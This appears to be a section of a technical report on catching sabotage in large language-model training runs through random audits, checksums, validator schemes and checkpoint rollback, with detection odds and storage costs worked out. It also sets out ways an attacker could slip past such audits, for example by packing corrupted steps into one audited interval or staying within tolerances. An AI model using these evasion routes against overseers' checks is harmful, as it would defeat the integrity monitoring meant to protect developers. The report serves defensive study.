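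Checksums can also give some protection if the defender adds randomness. The row-sum test always uses a column of ones, so errors that cancel out within a row always pass. Freivalds' algorithm replaces the ones with a column t of randomly chosen zeros and ones, and checks whether (AB)t = A(Bt). In the earlier example, where 51 replaces 50, the test catches the error only if the second entry of t is 1, which has a 50% chance of happening.

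*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) shows why each check has at least a 50% chance of catching a wrong result, whatever errors the attacker chooses. If an entry is wrong, then once the random choices for all the other columns are settled, at most one of the two choices for that entry's column can make the errors in its row cancel. This holds whatever the attacker has learned from earlier checks, as long as the matrices and the claimed result are fixed before the defender draws the random vector t. With ten independent draws, a wrong result has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing.

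*Maverick* (2026) gives a stronger bound for exact arithmetic over a finite field, a number system with a fixed number of elements. If the field has a billion elements, a check using one random draw has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of missing a wrong result. Training uses floating-point numbers, so the defender must allow for rounding. Neither bound covers errors smaller than that allowance. Recomputing a few rows exactly would catch small errors in those rows but not elsewhere.

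How long the test takes relative to the multiplication depends on the size of the matrices. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) measured the test with ten random columns on an NVIDIA H100. It took 8.1% as long as the multiplication for 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, and 0.48% as long for 32,768 by 32,768. At the smaller size, the test needs less than 1% as much arithmetic as the multiplication, but the chip spends much of the time moving numbers in and out of memory. These measurements used 32-bit numbers. Training usually multiplies 16-bit numbers, which is faster, so the test would probably take a larger share of the time.

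A defender can reduce that overhead by testing only a random sample of the multiplications. If the defender tests 10% of them with ten random columns each, a wrong result has at least a 9.99% chance of being caught, provided the error is larger than the rounding allowance. For 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, this would add about 0.8% to the time spent on multiplication. Replaying the same 10% in full would add 10% but would also catch errors within the rounding allowance.

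## Auditing steps at random: the odds of catching a given number of corrupted steps

A random audit chooses which steps to recompute by chance, so an attacker who can't predict the choice can't escape detection just by keeping every monitored number in its normal range. The chance of detection then depends on how much of the run the defender recomputes and how much the attacker corrupts.

Suppose the defender audits each step with probability q, drawing separately for every step, and an audit always recognises corruption. A single corrupted step escapes with probability 1 − q. Two both escape with probability (1 − q)², and k of them all escape with probability (1 − q)^k. The defender therefore catches at least one with probability

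1 − (1 − q)^k

| Audit rate q | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | k for a 50% chance | k for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | 693 | 2,995 |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.996% | 69 | 299 |
| 10% | 10% | 65.1% | 99.997% | over 99.999% | 7 | 29 |

At q = 1%, the defender replays about 1,000 of the reference run's 100,000 steps, which takes about 56,000 chip-hours. An attacker who corrupts 299 steps, or 0.3% of the run, has a 95% chance of being caught, while one who needs to corrupt only a single step has a 1% chance.

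For small q, the formula is close to 1 − e^(−qk). The defender can expect to audit qk corrupted steps, and the chance of catching at least one is about 50% when qk is 0.7 and about 95% when it is 3. For a 95% chance, the defender must audit a fraction q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k) of all steps, which is 3% if 100 steps are corrupted, 26% if ten are and 95% if only one is.

Random audits are a poor substitute for triggered checks when the errors are accidental. At the rates Google reported for Gemini 2.5, triggered checks would replay 0.25% of the reference run's steps and find 15 corrupted ones. Replaying the same number of steps at random would have only a 3.7% chance of finding any of those 15. Random audits work much better against a defective chip that keeps making mistakes. A chip that errs in one step out of 100 would corrupt 1,000 steps over the run, so auditing 1% of steps at random would almost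 certainly catch at least one of them.

Sampling schemes for hardware faults can improve on uniform random sampling by using what engineers know about faults. *Orthrus* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) repeats a sample of the operations in cloud software on a different processor core. It prioritises operations it hasn't checked recently, because a faulty processor tends to fail repeatedly in the same operation. It found 87% of injected data corruptions with one core reserved for checking and 96% with four, and it slowed the software by 2–6%. These detection rates don't apply to an attacker, who could corrupt an operation just after a check.

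### How nuclear inspectors choose a sample

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faces a similar problem when its inspectors look for missing nuclear material. They can't measure every container precisely, so they measure a random sample. They choose a fixed number n of the N containers and never pick the same one twice. If k containers are short of material, the chance of picking at least one of them is

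1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. As Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, explain, the agency's formula for the sample size rests on an approximation to this exact probability.

For the reference run, a fixed sample and separate draws give nearly the same odds. With 1,000 audits and 100 corrupted steps, both give 63.4%. The difference is larger when there are few pieces to choose from. With 100 pieces, ten of them corrupted, a fixed sample of ten gives 67.0% and separate draws at 10% give 65.1%.

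The inspectors must also allow for measurement error. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, combine the chance of choosing a container that is short of material with the chance of recognising the shortfall. Inspectors treat a container as defective only if its measured content is more than three standard deviations below the declared amount. Someone who takes a little from many containers is more likely to have one of them in the sample, but each shortfall is harder to recognise. The agency assumes that the thief chooses the number of containers that makes detection least likely, and reports the odds for that worst case.

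An example in the paper uses invented but realistic numbers for a uranium enrichment plant. Inspectors measure 44 of 500 cylinders of enriched uranium. A thief who nearly empties one cylinder gets about 80% of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one nuclear weapon, and has an 8.8% chance of being detected. Taking the rest from the plant's depleted uranium raises that chance to only 11.2%, while taking the full amount from two enriched cylinders would raise it to about 17%.

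A defender should make the same worst-case assumption about a training run. The attacker can choose how many steps to corrupt, how large to make each error and which kinds of computation to attack. Odds calculated separately for each kind of computation can therefore overstate the chance of catching an attack that mixes them.

### Audits that can miss corruption

Let c be the probability that an audit recognises the corruption in a step it replays. A corrupted step then escapes with probability 1 − qc, and the defender catches at least one of k with probability

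1 − (1 − qc)^k

Replaying a corrupted step may not reveal the corruption if the comparison allows a tolerance, both copies contain the same error, or the replay omits the operation that went wrong. Let c be the chance that a replay does reveal it. At an audit rate of 1%, a 95% chance of detection requires 299 corrupted steps if c = 1, 598 if c = 0.5 and 2,995 if c = 0.1. Raising c from 0.1 to 1 therefore helps as much as replaying ten times as many steps.

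The formula assumes that each audit is an independent chance to recognise the error. If the check misses the same kind of corruption every time, more audits don't help, just as comparing two copies doesn't reveal an error they share. The defender therefore needs to use the lowest c among the kinds of corruption an attacker could produce, not an average from tests with random faults.

The same quantities determine how many corrupted steps enter the model before an audit reveals one. Let M be the average number up to and including the step that the defender catches, assuming the attacker continues until then. The first corrupted step always counts. With probability 1 − qc the defender misses it, and the expected wait starts again:

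M = 1 + (1 − qc)M, so M = 1/(qc)

With q = 1% and c = 1, an attacker corrupts 100 steps on average, including the one the defender catches. The attacker's pace changes how long this takes, but not the average number of corrupted steps. In the reference run, an attacker who corrupts every step lasts about 33 minutes on average, and one who corrupts one step in 100 lasts 10,000 steps, or 2.3 days. The defender would catch half of all attackers by their 69th corrupted step. The average is higher because a few attackers last much longer.

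These figures assume that the result of each audit arrives immediately. If it arrives later, the attacker has time to corrupt more steps.

### Throwing out everything an attacker touched

After catching one corrupted step, the defender can undo all of them, including the 99 earlier ones, by returning to a checkpoint from before the first. This idea appears in early work on volunteer computing, in which projects such as SETI@home divide a calculation among strangers' home computers. Some volunteers may return false results on purpose. Ordinary checksums won't stop them, because they can reverse-engineer the program and produce valid checksums for bad data.

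Sarmenta's *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation* proposes spot-checking these volunteers at a rate q. If the coordinator catches one, it discards all of that volunteer's results and, if possible, bans the volunteer. Spot-checking makes the calculation take 1/(1 − q) times as long, or 1.01 times at q = 1%, whereas voting makes it take at least twice as long.

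Discarding earlier work changes the attacker's best plan. If an attacker intends to corrupt k steps and they survive only if every one escapes, the expected number that survive is

k(1 − q)^k

The average number of corrupted steps that survive is largest when k is about 1/q, where it equals about 1/(eq). At q = 1%, the attacker does best by corrupting about 100 steps, of which 37 survive on average, however long the run is. The average is 37 because there is a 37% chance that all 100 remain and a 63% chance that none do. If 100 corrupted steps are enough to do serious harm, the defender should worry more about the 37% chance than about the average.

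Sarmenta's limit on the share of wrong results has the same form. If a fraction f of the workers are saboteurs and each worker does n pieces of work, the average share of accepted results that are wrong is at most about

(1/(qne)) × f/(1 − f)

With 20% saboteurs, a 10% audit rate and 50 pieces per worker, this is 1.8%. Without checks it could be 20%. For much lower error rates, Sarmenta combines spot-checks with voting. In simulations with 20% saboteurs, the combination reached an error rate of one in a million in about three times the normal running time, while voting alone would have taken more than 32 times the normal running time.

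Spot-checks work much less well if a banned saboteur can return under a new name. If saboteurs leave after l pieces of work, the limit becomes roughly f/(ql). With l = 10 and the same values of f and q, the limit is 20%, no better than with no checks. In a data centre, removing a machine may achieve little unless the defender also shuts out the person or program responsible.

### Whole steps or single groups

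A random audit can check just part of a step. The reference run has 64 data-parallel groups, so replaying one randomly chosen group's share of every step takes 1/64, or 1.6%, of the run's arithmetic. Replaying all 64 shares in a random 1/64 of the steps takes the same amount.

If the attacker corrupts one group's gradient in a step, both designs have a 1/64 chance of catching it. If the attacker corrupts m groups in the same step, replaying whole steps still gives a 1/64 chance, but the group lottery gives m/64. Over k such steps, the odds for the two designs are

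whole steps: 1 − (63/64)^k

one group per step: 1 − (1 − m/64)^k

| Groups corrupted in each of ten steps | Whole steps, audited at a rate of 1/64 | One random group in every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| 4 | 14.6% | 47.6% |
| 8 | 14.6% | 73.7% |
| 64 | 14.6% | 100% |

If each corrupted step affects only one group, both methods need 191 corrupted steps for a 95% chance of catching the attacker. If each affects eight groups, the group lottery needs only 23, while whole-step audits still need 191. The group lottery would catch a software change that affects every group in the first corrupted step, if the checker runs a clean copy of the software.

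An attacker who knows that the audited group is chosen at random would probably corrupt only one group, and the two designs are then equally likely to catch the corruption. But the error in that group's gradient has to be 64 times as large as the error each group would need if the attacker spread it evenly over all of them to shift the average by the same amount. A larger error is more likely to set off a triggered check, so random and triggered checks work well together.

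Grouping many consecutive steps into one piece lowers the odds of catching corruption in consecutive steps. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) audits intervals of up to 2,000 steps to reduce the data the checker needs. The reference run would have 50 such intervals. If an attacker corrupted 299 consecutive steps, those steps would fall within one or two intervals, so an audit rate of 1% would have at most a 2% chance of catching them, compared with 95% if each step were drawn separately. The k in the formula has to count corrupted pieces of the size drawn for audit, and an attacker can keep k low by concentrating the corruption in a few large pieces.

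### What a group audit leaves unchecked

Replaying g₁₇ checks only group 17's forward and backward passes. It doesn't check whether the chips correctly combined the 64 gradients, shortened the combined gradient if it exceeded a length limit, updated the optimizer's running averages and the weights, or passed the new weights to the next step. Group audits therefore can't catch an attacker who corrupts only these operations, even over thousands of steps.

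A whole-step audit can include averaging the gradients and updating the weights, but a defender could repeat these operations in every step because they take very little arithmetic. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, a batch of 16.8 million tokens requires about 100 million operations per weight. Adding 64 gradients and applying AdamW takes fewer than 100 operations per weight, so repeating them would add only about a millionth to the arithmetic. Moving the gradients to an independent checker would be much harder than repeating the calculations.

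The handover needs only the comparison of fingerprints described earlier. Together, these checks leave the lottery to cover the expensive part of the step.

### Gupta and Vaidya's randomized scheme

The reactive redundancy scheme described earlier makes extra copies of every share in every step. Gupta and Vaidya also propose a version that does this only in randomly chosen steps. Each worker first computes its own share once. Before updating the weights, the coordinator checks the step with probability q by having other workers compute the same shares. If the answers for a share differ, the coordinator takes a vote and removes the bad workers, as before.

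An unaudited step has an efficiency of 1, because the update uses every gradient that the workers compute. An audited step has an efficiency of at least 1/(2f + 1), where f is the largest number of workers that the attacker may control. The expected efficiency is therefore at least

(1 − q) + q/(2f + 1) = 1 − q × 2f/(2f + 1)

With q = 1%, the average efficiency per step is 99.3% for f = 1 and 99.0% for f = 10. These figures overstate the scheme's efficiency because they average the efficiencies of the steps instead of comparing total amounts of work. If f = 10, an audited step may need 21 copies of every share. Over 100 steps, one of them audited, the workers would then do 99 + 21 = 120 steps' worth of computation, for a true efficiency of 83%. If there are no disagreements, 11 copies are enough, and the efficiency is 91%.

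Most of that extra computation is needed because there is no trusted machine to do the replays. Gupta and Vaidya note that the coordinator could compute the gradients itself and compare them with the workers' answers. Auditing 1% of steps would then add 1% to the computation, whatever the value of f.

Their formula for identifying a bad worker includes its pace. If it tampers with a step with probability at least p, independently each time, the chance that it remains unidentified after t steps is at most

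(1 − qp)^t

With q and p both at 1%, the chance that a worker remains unidentified falls to one half after about 6,900 steps, or a day and a half of the reference run, and to less than 1 in 20,000 by the end. But a worker that tampers with an average of only one step per run has a 99% chance of remaining unidentified.

Gupta and Vaidya prove that the coordinator will almost surely identify any worker that keeps tampering. They treat a worker that eventually stops tampering as harmless, because training would converge to the same result from any starting point. That assumption is reasonable for the mathematical problem they study, but a language-model run ends after a limited number of steps and could end with many different sets of weights, so early corruption may have a lasting effect.

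Audits also do little to keep faulty gradients out in the meantime. If none of the f bad workers has been identified, the probability that a given update is faulty is

(1 − (1 − p)^f) × (1 − q)

With three bad workers that each tamper with 10% of steps, 27.1% of updates would be faulty without audits. Auditing 1% of the steps lowers this to 26.8%. Almost all the benefit of auditing comes from removing the bad workers and, if the defender can, rolling back the damage.

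The paper also suggests changing q during training, with more checks when the loss is high. This makes sense if the aim is faster convergence, but it would make sabotage less likely to be caught late in the run, when the loss is low. Another suggestion is to check unusual gradients and workers with poor records more often. A defender can do this safely by keeping a fixed minimum rate for everything else, so that the basic formula still applies at that rate.

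### Random validators with real attackers in the run

Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2022), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, tested random audits against deliberate attacks. Their method is for volunteers who train a model together without a trusted coordinator. Each machine first publishes a fingerprint of its gradient. After the step, the machines jointly generate a random number, which determines a few validators and the machine each will check. During the next step, each validator recomputes that machine's earlier gradient instead of computing a new one of its own.

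If the fingerprints differ, the validator makes an accusation, and all the other machines repeat the calculation. They ban the accused machine if its result was wrong and the accuser if it was right. This stops attackers from using false accusations to remove honest machines, at least while fewer than half of the machines are malicious. The method also limits how far any single gradient can pull the average during one step.

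The researchers trained an image classifier on 16 machines, seven of which behaved normally for the first 1,000 steps and then attacked in every step. In most experiments, the honest machines banned all seven within 150 steps. With the stricter limit on each gradient's influence, one validator per step was enough for the model to recover from every type of attack but one. That attack kept its false gradients within the normal spread of the honest ones, and the model needed two validators to recover from it.

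The formula with q and c gives a similar result. With one validator per step, a given machine has a 1/16 chance of being reviewed. Nine of the 15 possible validators are honest, and the dishonest ones never accuse anyone, so c = 0.6. This gives a 3.75% chance of catching a given attacker in one step, and only 0.3% of attackers would remain uncaught after 150 steps. The odds of catching an attacker improve as the number of dishonest validators falls.

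When the malicious machines attacked only every tenth step, the attacks lasted about ten times as long but had a smaller effect at their peak. One validator was then enough in every case. This also fits the formula, in which attacking less often lets an attacker last longer but not corrupt more steps.

In a larger test, Gorbunov and colleagues trained a small language model on 64 machines, 31 of them malicious. With four validators per step, the honest machines banned all 31 within 100–150 steps. Training caught up with the attack-free run after about 150 steps.

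Validators don't contribute gradients, so one validator among 16 machines reduces throughput by 6.25%, and two by 12.5%. In the reference run, using one of the 64 groups as the validator in each step would reduce throughput by 1.6%. This is the group lottery described earlier, but without buying extra chips. In the language-model experiment on 16 machines, limiting individual gradients also took time, but less than 3% of the step normally and less than 4% during an attack.

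The averaging of gradients also needs checking, because each machine averages one section of them and a malicious machine could return a false result. Repeating every average would require too much communication. Instead, the machines publish fingerprints of their averages, then draw a random direction, and each reports one number that measures its own gradient's contribution along that direction. If an average is correct, these numbers add up to zero. Validators also check that the machines they review reported the right numbers.

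These results are better evidence about sabotage than the hardware studies, because the attackers acted deliberately and worked together. But the models were small, and every machine could recompute another's gradient by itself. The researchers judged success by accuracy and loss, so the experiments don't show whether a brief attack could leave a hidden change in behaviour. The bans worked because the attackers controlled particular machines, not the software that every machine ran.

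### Random recomputation since 2025

Projects that train models on other people's computers now use similar random audits. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in which these computers generate the answers the model learns from, and a verifier can check a random sample. The computers' owners don't know in advance which answers the verifier will check, and they lose rewards or pay a penalty if an answer fails.

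Checking an answer can be up to 100 times faster than generating it, because the checker has the finished text and can process all of it at once. At that speed, checking every answer would add about 1% to the compute time for generating them, and checking a 10% sample would add 0.1%. The forward and backward passes of an ordinary training step cannot be checked faster this way, because replaying them takes as much arithmetic as running them the first time.

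Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, compare random replays with checks for unusual statistics. One scientist submits a record of a training run, and another checks it both ways. When the record was a forgery that reused statistics from genuine training, none of the statistical detectors the researchers tested could tell it from an honest run, but replaying randomly chosen segments exposed such forgeries. This supports the earlier argument that a defender can't rely on triggers against someone who knows what the triggers measure.

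Their formula starts from the number of segments replayed rather than the number corrupted. If a fraction s of the segments is false and the checker replays n of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is at least 1 − (1 − s)^n. For a long training run, this gives almost the same answer as 1 − (1 − q)^k, since both depend on the expected number of false pieces in the sample. The measured detection rates roughly matched the formula. The tests used models with only 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, and the procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model once. Most of that computation was for a complete reference run used in the statistical check, and the replays for each submission took less than 1.5 seconds.

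OVIG, the system that audits long intervals, is for organisations that pay an outside provider to adapt an existing model. After the provider has committed to its results, a committee replays randomly chosen intervals. The committee may use different chips from the provider, so it accepts small differences in the gradients, up to limits measured in honest runs. In tests on language, image and diffusion models, the audits detected skipped data, outdated gradients and similar shortcuts. An attacker who stayed within the limits failed to change the model's behaviour as intended. In one configuration, the audits added 14.3% to the computation.

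A check that accepts small differences up to a limit sometimes rejects correct steps. Su and colleagues report false rejections in fewer than 0.5% of cases when the training settings stayed the same, and in up to 1.1% when they reused the limits under different settings. If 0.5% of correct steps failed, 1,000 audits of the reference run would produce about five false alarms, which exact comparison would avoid.

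OVIG and INTELLECT-2 both rely partly on financial penalties. Suppose a provider could save $10,000 by cheating but would lose a $1 million deposit if an audit revealed it. Even a 2% chance of detection makes cheating unprofitable, because the expected loss is about $20,000. That may deter a provider who wants to save on computing. It gives much less protection against an attacker who values the sabotage more than the deposit, or an AI system that has no deposit to lose.

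## What a random audit costs beyond the repeated arithmetic

Auditing 1% of a run adds 1% to its arithmetic, but a badly arranged audit at that rate can add more than 30% to the cost of the run. Most of the difference depends on how the checker gets the weights from the start of the audited step, because training overwrites them 20 seconds later.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that a trusted cluster replay parts of large training runs to verify that developers keep to agreed rules. It lists three ongoing overheads: pauses to save the weights, storage, and computing for the replays. A defender who finds corruption also has to throw work away.

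### What a replay needs

Suppose the reference run trains a model with one trillion weights. The chips calculate with 16-bit weights, which take 2 bytes each. For each weight, AdamW also keeps a 32-bit copy and two 32-bit running averages, which add 12 bytes.

| What the checker needs for one step | Size |
|---|---|
| Weights, in 16 bits | 2 TB |
| Training text for all 64 groups, at 4 bytes per token | 67 MB |
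| Random seeds and settings | negligible |
| Fingerprints of the 64 original gradients | 2 KB |
| Optimizer state, only if the audit includes the update | 12 TB |

The 16-bit weights are rounded versions of the 32-bit copy, so a full checkpoint can leave them out. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes 55 days of a production run training a 102-billion-parameter model on 60 eight-chip machines. Each checkpoint took up 1,295 GB, which gives a similar figure of 12.7 bytes per parameter. At that rate, the full state of the reference run would take up 12.7 TB.

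### Auditing while the weights are still in memory

Auditing a step adds the least overhead just before the update, when every group still holds the weights needed to repeat it. Each group passes its text, about 1 MB, to a neighbour, and all 64 groups compute a second share. The system then compares fingerprints of the gradients. This requires no storage, and each repeat runs on different machines from the original. At q = 1%, the run does this about 1,000 times, which takes 5.6 hours in total, a throughput overhead of 0.99%.

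If the audit includes the update, the chips have to keep the old optimizer state a little longer. The full state takes up about 1.3 GB per chip when spread over 10,000 chips.

The same audit rate slows training far more if the lottery picks single shares and the whole run waits for each replay. With 64 shares per step, the lottery has a 47% chance (1 − 0.99⁶⁴) of picking at least one. Nearly half the steps would then take twice as long, which would cut throughput by 32%, although the chips would still repeat only 1% of the arithmetic. To avoid this, the defender can have one group do replays instead of its normal work in each step, as Gorbunov and colleagues did, or send the replays to separate chips.

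Immediate audits also have to run inside the training cluster. They can't use a second site with its own staff and software, and anyone who controls the cluster can see which steps it repeats.

### Saving the sampled steps for later

A defender who wants a separate site to do the replays can save the state of each sampled step. If the system saved only the chosen steps before running them, an attacker could see which steps not to sabotage. The system therefore has to keep every step's starting weights until the step ends and the random draw is made. One copy of the weights, spread over all the chips, takes only 0.2 GB per chip.

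At q = 1%, the 1,000 sampled steps produce 2,000 TB of weights, or 12,700 TB with the optimizer state. The entire storage system in Lablup's cluster held about 2,250 TB. But the defender can delete each state once its audit has passed. If audits finish within a day, about 43 states are waiting at any time, and they take up 86 TB, or about 550 TB with the optimizer state. Nguyen and colleagues similarly needed 5 to 17 times less storage for their small models when they handled one pass through the data at a time instead of keeping every checkpoint until the end.

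Saving also takes time. Lablup estimates that each save took 18 to 32 seconds. If storage speed grew in proportion to the model and training paused for the whole save, 1,000 extra saves would add 5 to 9 hours, or 0.9% to 1.6% of the run. The pause could be much shorter, because chips can copy their state to the host machine's memory and resume training while the host writes the copy to storage.

Saving every step is much harder and would produce 1.27 million TB over the reference run. The best system tested in *LayerCheck* (2026) still lengthened the training of small models by 11.7% to 20% when it saved every step. *AdaCheck* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports checkpoints 6 to 896 times smaller than those of earlier systems, with almost no loss of throughput. Part of that reduction comes from leaving out duplicate copies. The 12.7 TB figure for the reference run already counts each number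 about once, so its checkpoints would probably shrink less.

More detailed records let a checker replay a few layers instead of a whole step. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that records what passes between blocks of layers. The system made fine-tuning take 11% to 36% longer for models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, mostly because the chips had to stop and compute cryptographic fingerprints.

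### Replaying from the last checkpoint

The reference run already saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, so the defender could do without extra saves. To audit step 50,037, the checker loads the checkpoint from step 50,000 and runs 37 steps. If checkpoints are N steps apart, reaching and repeating one randomly chosen step takes on average

(N + 1)/2 steps

For N = 100, that is 50.5 steps, so 1,000 separate audits would repeat about half the run. The defender can save some of this work when the lottery picks several steps from the same interval, because one replay up to the last of them covers all the others. The average number of steps replayed per interval is then

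N − (1 − q)(1 − (1 − q)^N)/q

With N = 100 and q = 1%, this gives 37, so the defender repeats 37% of the run to audit at a nominal rate of 1%. Keeping pace with training on separate machines would take about 3,700 chips.

One group of 156 chips would be far too slow for this audit. To check group 17's share of step 50,037, the auditor must first recompute all 64 shares of the 36 steps before it, because each update uses the average of all 64 gradients. Only group 17's share of step 50,037 itself has to be recomputed.

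The additional replays also check the steps they pass through, but they repeat early steps in each interval more often than late ones. The first step after a checkpoint has a 63% chance of being repeated, and the last step before the next checkpoint has a 1% chance. An attacker who knows the checkpoint schedule can sabotage that last step, so the defender should not count on the extra coverage of earlier steps.

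### Auditing whole intervals

The audit can instead pick whole intervals between checkpoints at random. Replaying ten of the run's 1,000 intervals repeats exactly 1% of the steps and gives every step the same chance of being checked. But all 100 steps in an interval are replayed or skipped together, as in OVIG, so an attack confined to one interval has a 1% chance of being caught, however many steps it corrupts.

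More generally, an attacker who corrupts k consecutive steps can fit them into k/N intervals, rounded up. The table applies this to 100 corrupted steps.

| Steps per interval | States to save in full | Total size | Chance of detection at q = 1% | Audit rate for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1,270,000 TB | 63% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 127,000 TB | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 12,700 TB | 1% | 50% |
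| 1,000 | 100 | 1,270 TB | 1% | 50% |

A defender might still prefer long intervals because they reduce storage and computation. Su and colleagues modelled a million steps of fine-tuning 25 million weights, with a committee of five checkers and an audit rate of 1%. With one-step intervals, the provider had to store about 100 TB, and the total computation was 8.2 times that of training alone. Most of that computation went into fingerprinting a million saved states and repeatedly loading and authenticating them. With 100-step intervals, the total fell to 1.10 times training alone. With 2,000-step intervals, it fell to 1.03 times, and the provider had to store only about 50 GB.

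They recommend the longest interval that keeps two things below set limits: false rejections and the harm an attacker can do while staying within the tolerance. That rule leaves out how many corrupted steps can share one draw, so it is a poor choice against sabotage.

Auditing 1,000 separately drawn steps instead, with the starting state of each saved, raises the chance of catching those 100 steps from 1% to 63%. It takes as much storage as 1,000 regular checkpoints and the same 1% of arithmetic as auditing ten intervals.

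### Idle time or separate machines

SpareTrain and AEGIS run their checks while chips wait for data, and random audits could do the same. Chips in a well-tuned run calculate for at least 8.6 seconds of each 20-second step, so repeating 1% of the work takes an average of 0.09 seconds per step. The waits are long enough for this, but the chips would have to keep the old weights until the replay finished, which takes about 13 GB per chip if each group keeps its own copy. At best, auditing during the waits avoids the 1% loss of throughput.

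Separate machines need slightly more hardware. Repeating the arithmetic at q = 1% would keep 100 chips busy, but the defender has to reserve a whole group of 156, which adds 1.6% to the hardware, or 87,000 chip-hours over the run. For a defender worried about sabotage, the greater independence is probably worth the extra hardware.

One group can just about keep up. It repeats the 64 shares of a sampled step one after another, which takes about 21 minutes, and the lottery picks a new step every 33 minutes on average. Loading 2 TB of weights takes another 13 seconds at 151 GB per second, the average reading speed that Lablup measured during restarts. The group is therefore busy for a fraction ρ = 0.65 of the time. Sampled steps arrive at random, so some have to queue. If each audit takes time S, the average wait is

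ρS/(2(1 − ρ))

or about 20 minutes. The result arrives on average 41 minutes after the lottery picks the step, by which time training has moved on by 124 steps. Splitting each audit between two groups would reduce this to about 14 minutes.

These figures assume that the checking program stays running and only swaps the weights. In Lablup's cluster, loading the checkpoint and data at the start of a session took 33 minutes on average. If every audit began that way, loading alone would take 23 days for 1,000 audits, as long as the whole training run.

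Drawing shares separately also makes loading harder. The group would still repeat 64,000 shares, but they would come from about 47,000 different steps, each with its own 2 TB of weights. At the same reading speed, the group would be busy 96% of the time and the queue would become very long. Separate draws give better odds of catching an attacker who corrupts several groups at once, but the defender would need a second group to repeat the shares.

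Operators may already own enough spare machines. The cluster Lablup studied had three spares for 60 training machines. The same proportion would give the reference run 500 spare chips, or three groups. But some spares may be outside the run because they are unreliable. In Lablup's records, three of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of all exclusions from training. A defender should test spares before relying on them to check the run.

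### The work lost when an audit succeeds

Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, calculate the average time lost to a silent error as

half a checkpoint interval + detection delay + downtime + recovery time

They also show that the least time is wasted when the interval between checkpoints is about √(2Cμ), where C is the time to save a checkpoint and μ is the average time between errors. The detection delay doesn't affect this interval, because the system loses that time after every error however often it saves.

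When a run is sabotaged, most of the delay comes from corrupted steps that the random selection skipped. At q = 1%, the defender misses an average of 99 corrupted steps before catching one, and then has to discard everything since the first corrupted step. The table also includes 124 steps for the audit on one reserve group and 50 for half a checkpoint interval.

| How often the attacker corrupts a step | Steps discarded on average | Training time lost |
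|---|---|---|
| Every step | 273 | 1.5 hours |
| One in 10 | 1,164 | 6.5 hours |
| One in 100 | 10,074 | 2.3 days |

In the last case, speeding up each audit would barely reduce the loss, but doubling the audit rate would roughly halve it. Leaving all audits until training ends would make the loss much worse. *Trusting What You Cannot See* favors this where feasible because an attacker then can't learn from earlier audits, but if the audits found a corrupted step near the start of training, almost the entire run could be lost.

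Restarting usually adds less than this. *PHOENIX* (2026) reports 150 seconds for an ordinary restart of a 2.3-billion-parameter model on 64 machines, and about 30 seconds with its method for replacing failed machines during training. That method resumes from the latest progress, so it doesn't suit recovery from sabotage, when the operator needs to discard the latest weights.

### Finding a clean checkpoint

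The defender also has to work out where the corruption began. Aupy and colleagues suggest a binary search through the saved checkpoints, using a test that can recognise a corrupted state. A replay can't serve as that test, because it shows whether the chips computed an interval correctly from its starting weights, but not whether those weights were already corrupt. If an attacker corrupts intervals 20 and 80, a replay of interval 50 passes, and a binary search would wrongly rule out everything before it.

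To be certain that no interval was sabotaged, the defender has to replay every interval from a trusted checkpoint onwards, which takes as much computing as training again from there. Earlier audits can provide some confidence without any further computing. If random audits of 1% of steps found nothing in the first 40,000, an attack on 299 or more of those steps would have had at most a 5% chance of escaping detection, though a much smaller attack could easily have escaped.

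The clean checkpoint must also still exist. If one step in 100 is corrupted, covering 95% of cases means going back 29,900 steps, which requires 299 checkpoints, or about 3,800 TB. Keeping only every tenth of the older checkpoints would save most of that space but would mean discarding up to 900 more steps.

Saving checkpoints more often can make the problem worse if the number kept stays fixed. Aupy and colleagues give the example of a ten-day job that keeps only its last three checkpoints. When it saved one about every 100 minutes, the risk of having no clean checkpoint left was 1 in 2,617. When each save took a tenth as long, the interval that wasted the least time fell below 35 minutes, and the risk rose to 1 in 2.

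Imperfect checks can limit how many checkpoints the defender needs, but only under a particular assumption. Tremodeux, Benoit and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Detectors Versus Replication To Cope With Silent Errors*, assume that every later check has a new chance to notice an error, because its effects remain and grow. Even if each check has only a 20% chance, an error has less than a one-in-a-million chance of going unnoticed for more than about 60 steps. If D is the longest delay and checkpoints are M steps apart, the number to keep is

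k = (D − 1)/M, rounded up, + 1

With D = 62 and M = 100, two are enough. In their simulations, imperfect checks usually wasted much less time than running everything twice.

Triggered checks may fit this model for accidental faults, but random audits do not, because replaying step 51 from its recorded starting weights can't reveal an error in step 50. Each corrupted step has one chance of being selected for audit, and if it isn't selected, later audits of other steps won't catch it.

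### False alarms

With exact comparison, a mismatch should mean that one of the two computations went wrong, but the error may be in the audit. At the rate Lei and colleagues observed in production, a reserve of 156 chips has about a 4% chance of a noticed corruption incident during the run. Comparing within a tolerance produces more false alarms, about five at the 0.5% rate given earlier.

The amount of computing lost to an alarm depends mostly on how the defender responds. If the defender restarted from the checkpoint before the audited step each time, five false alarms would discard about 4.8 hours of training, or 0.9% of the run. That is nearly as much computing as the audits use. Repeating the audit on a second reserve group takes 21 minutes and doesn't interrupt training. If the defender rolled back only when the second audit also failed, they would avoid most of the loss, though a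 real attack would continue for another 64 steps.

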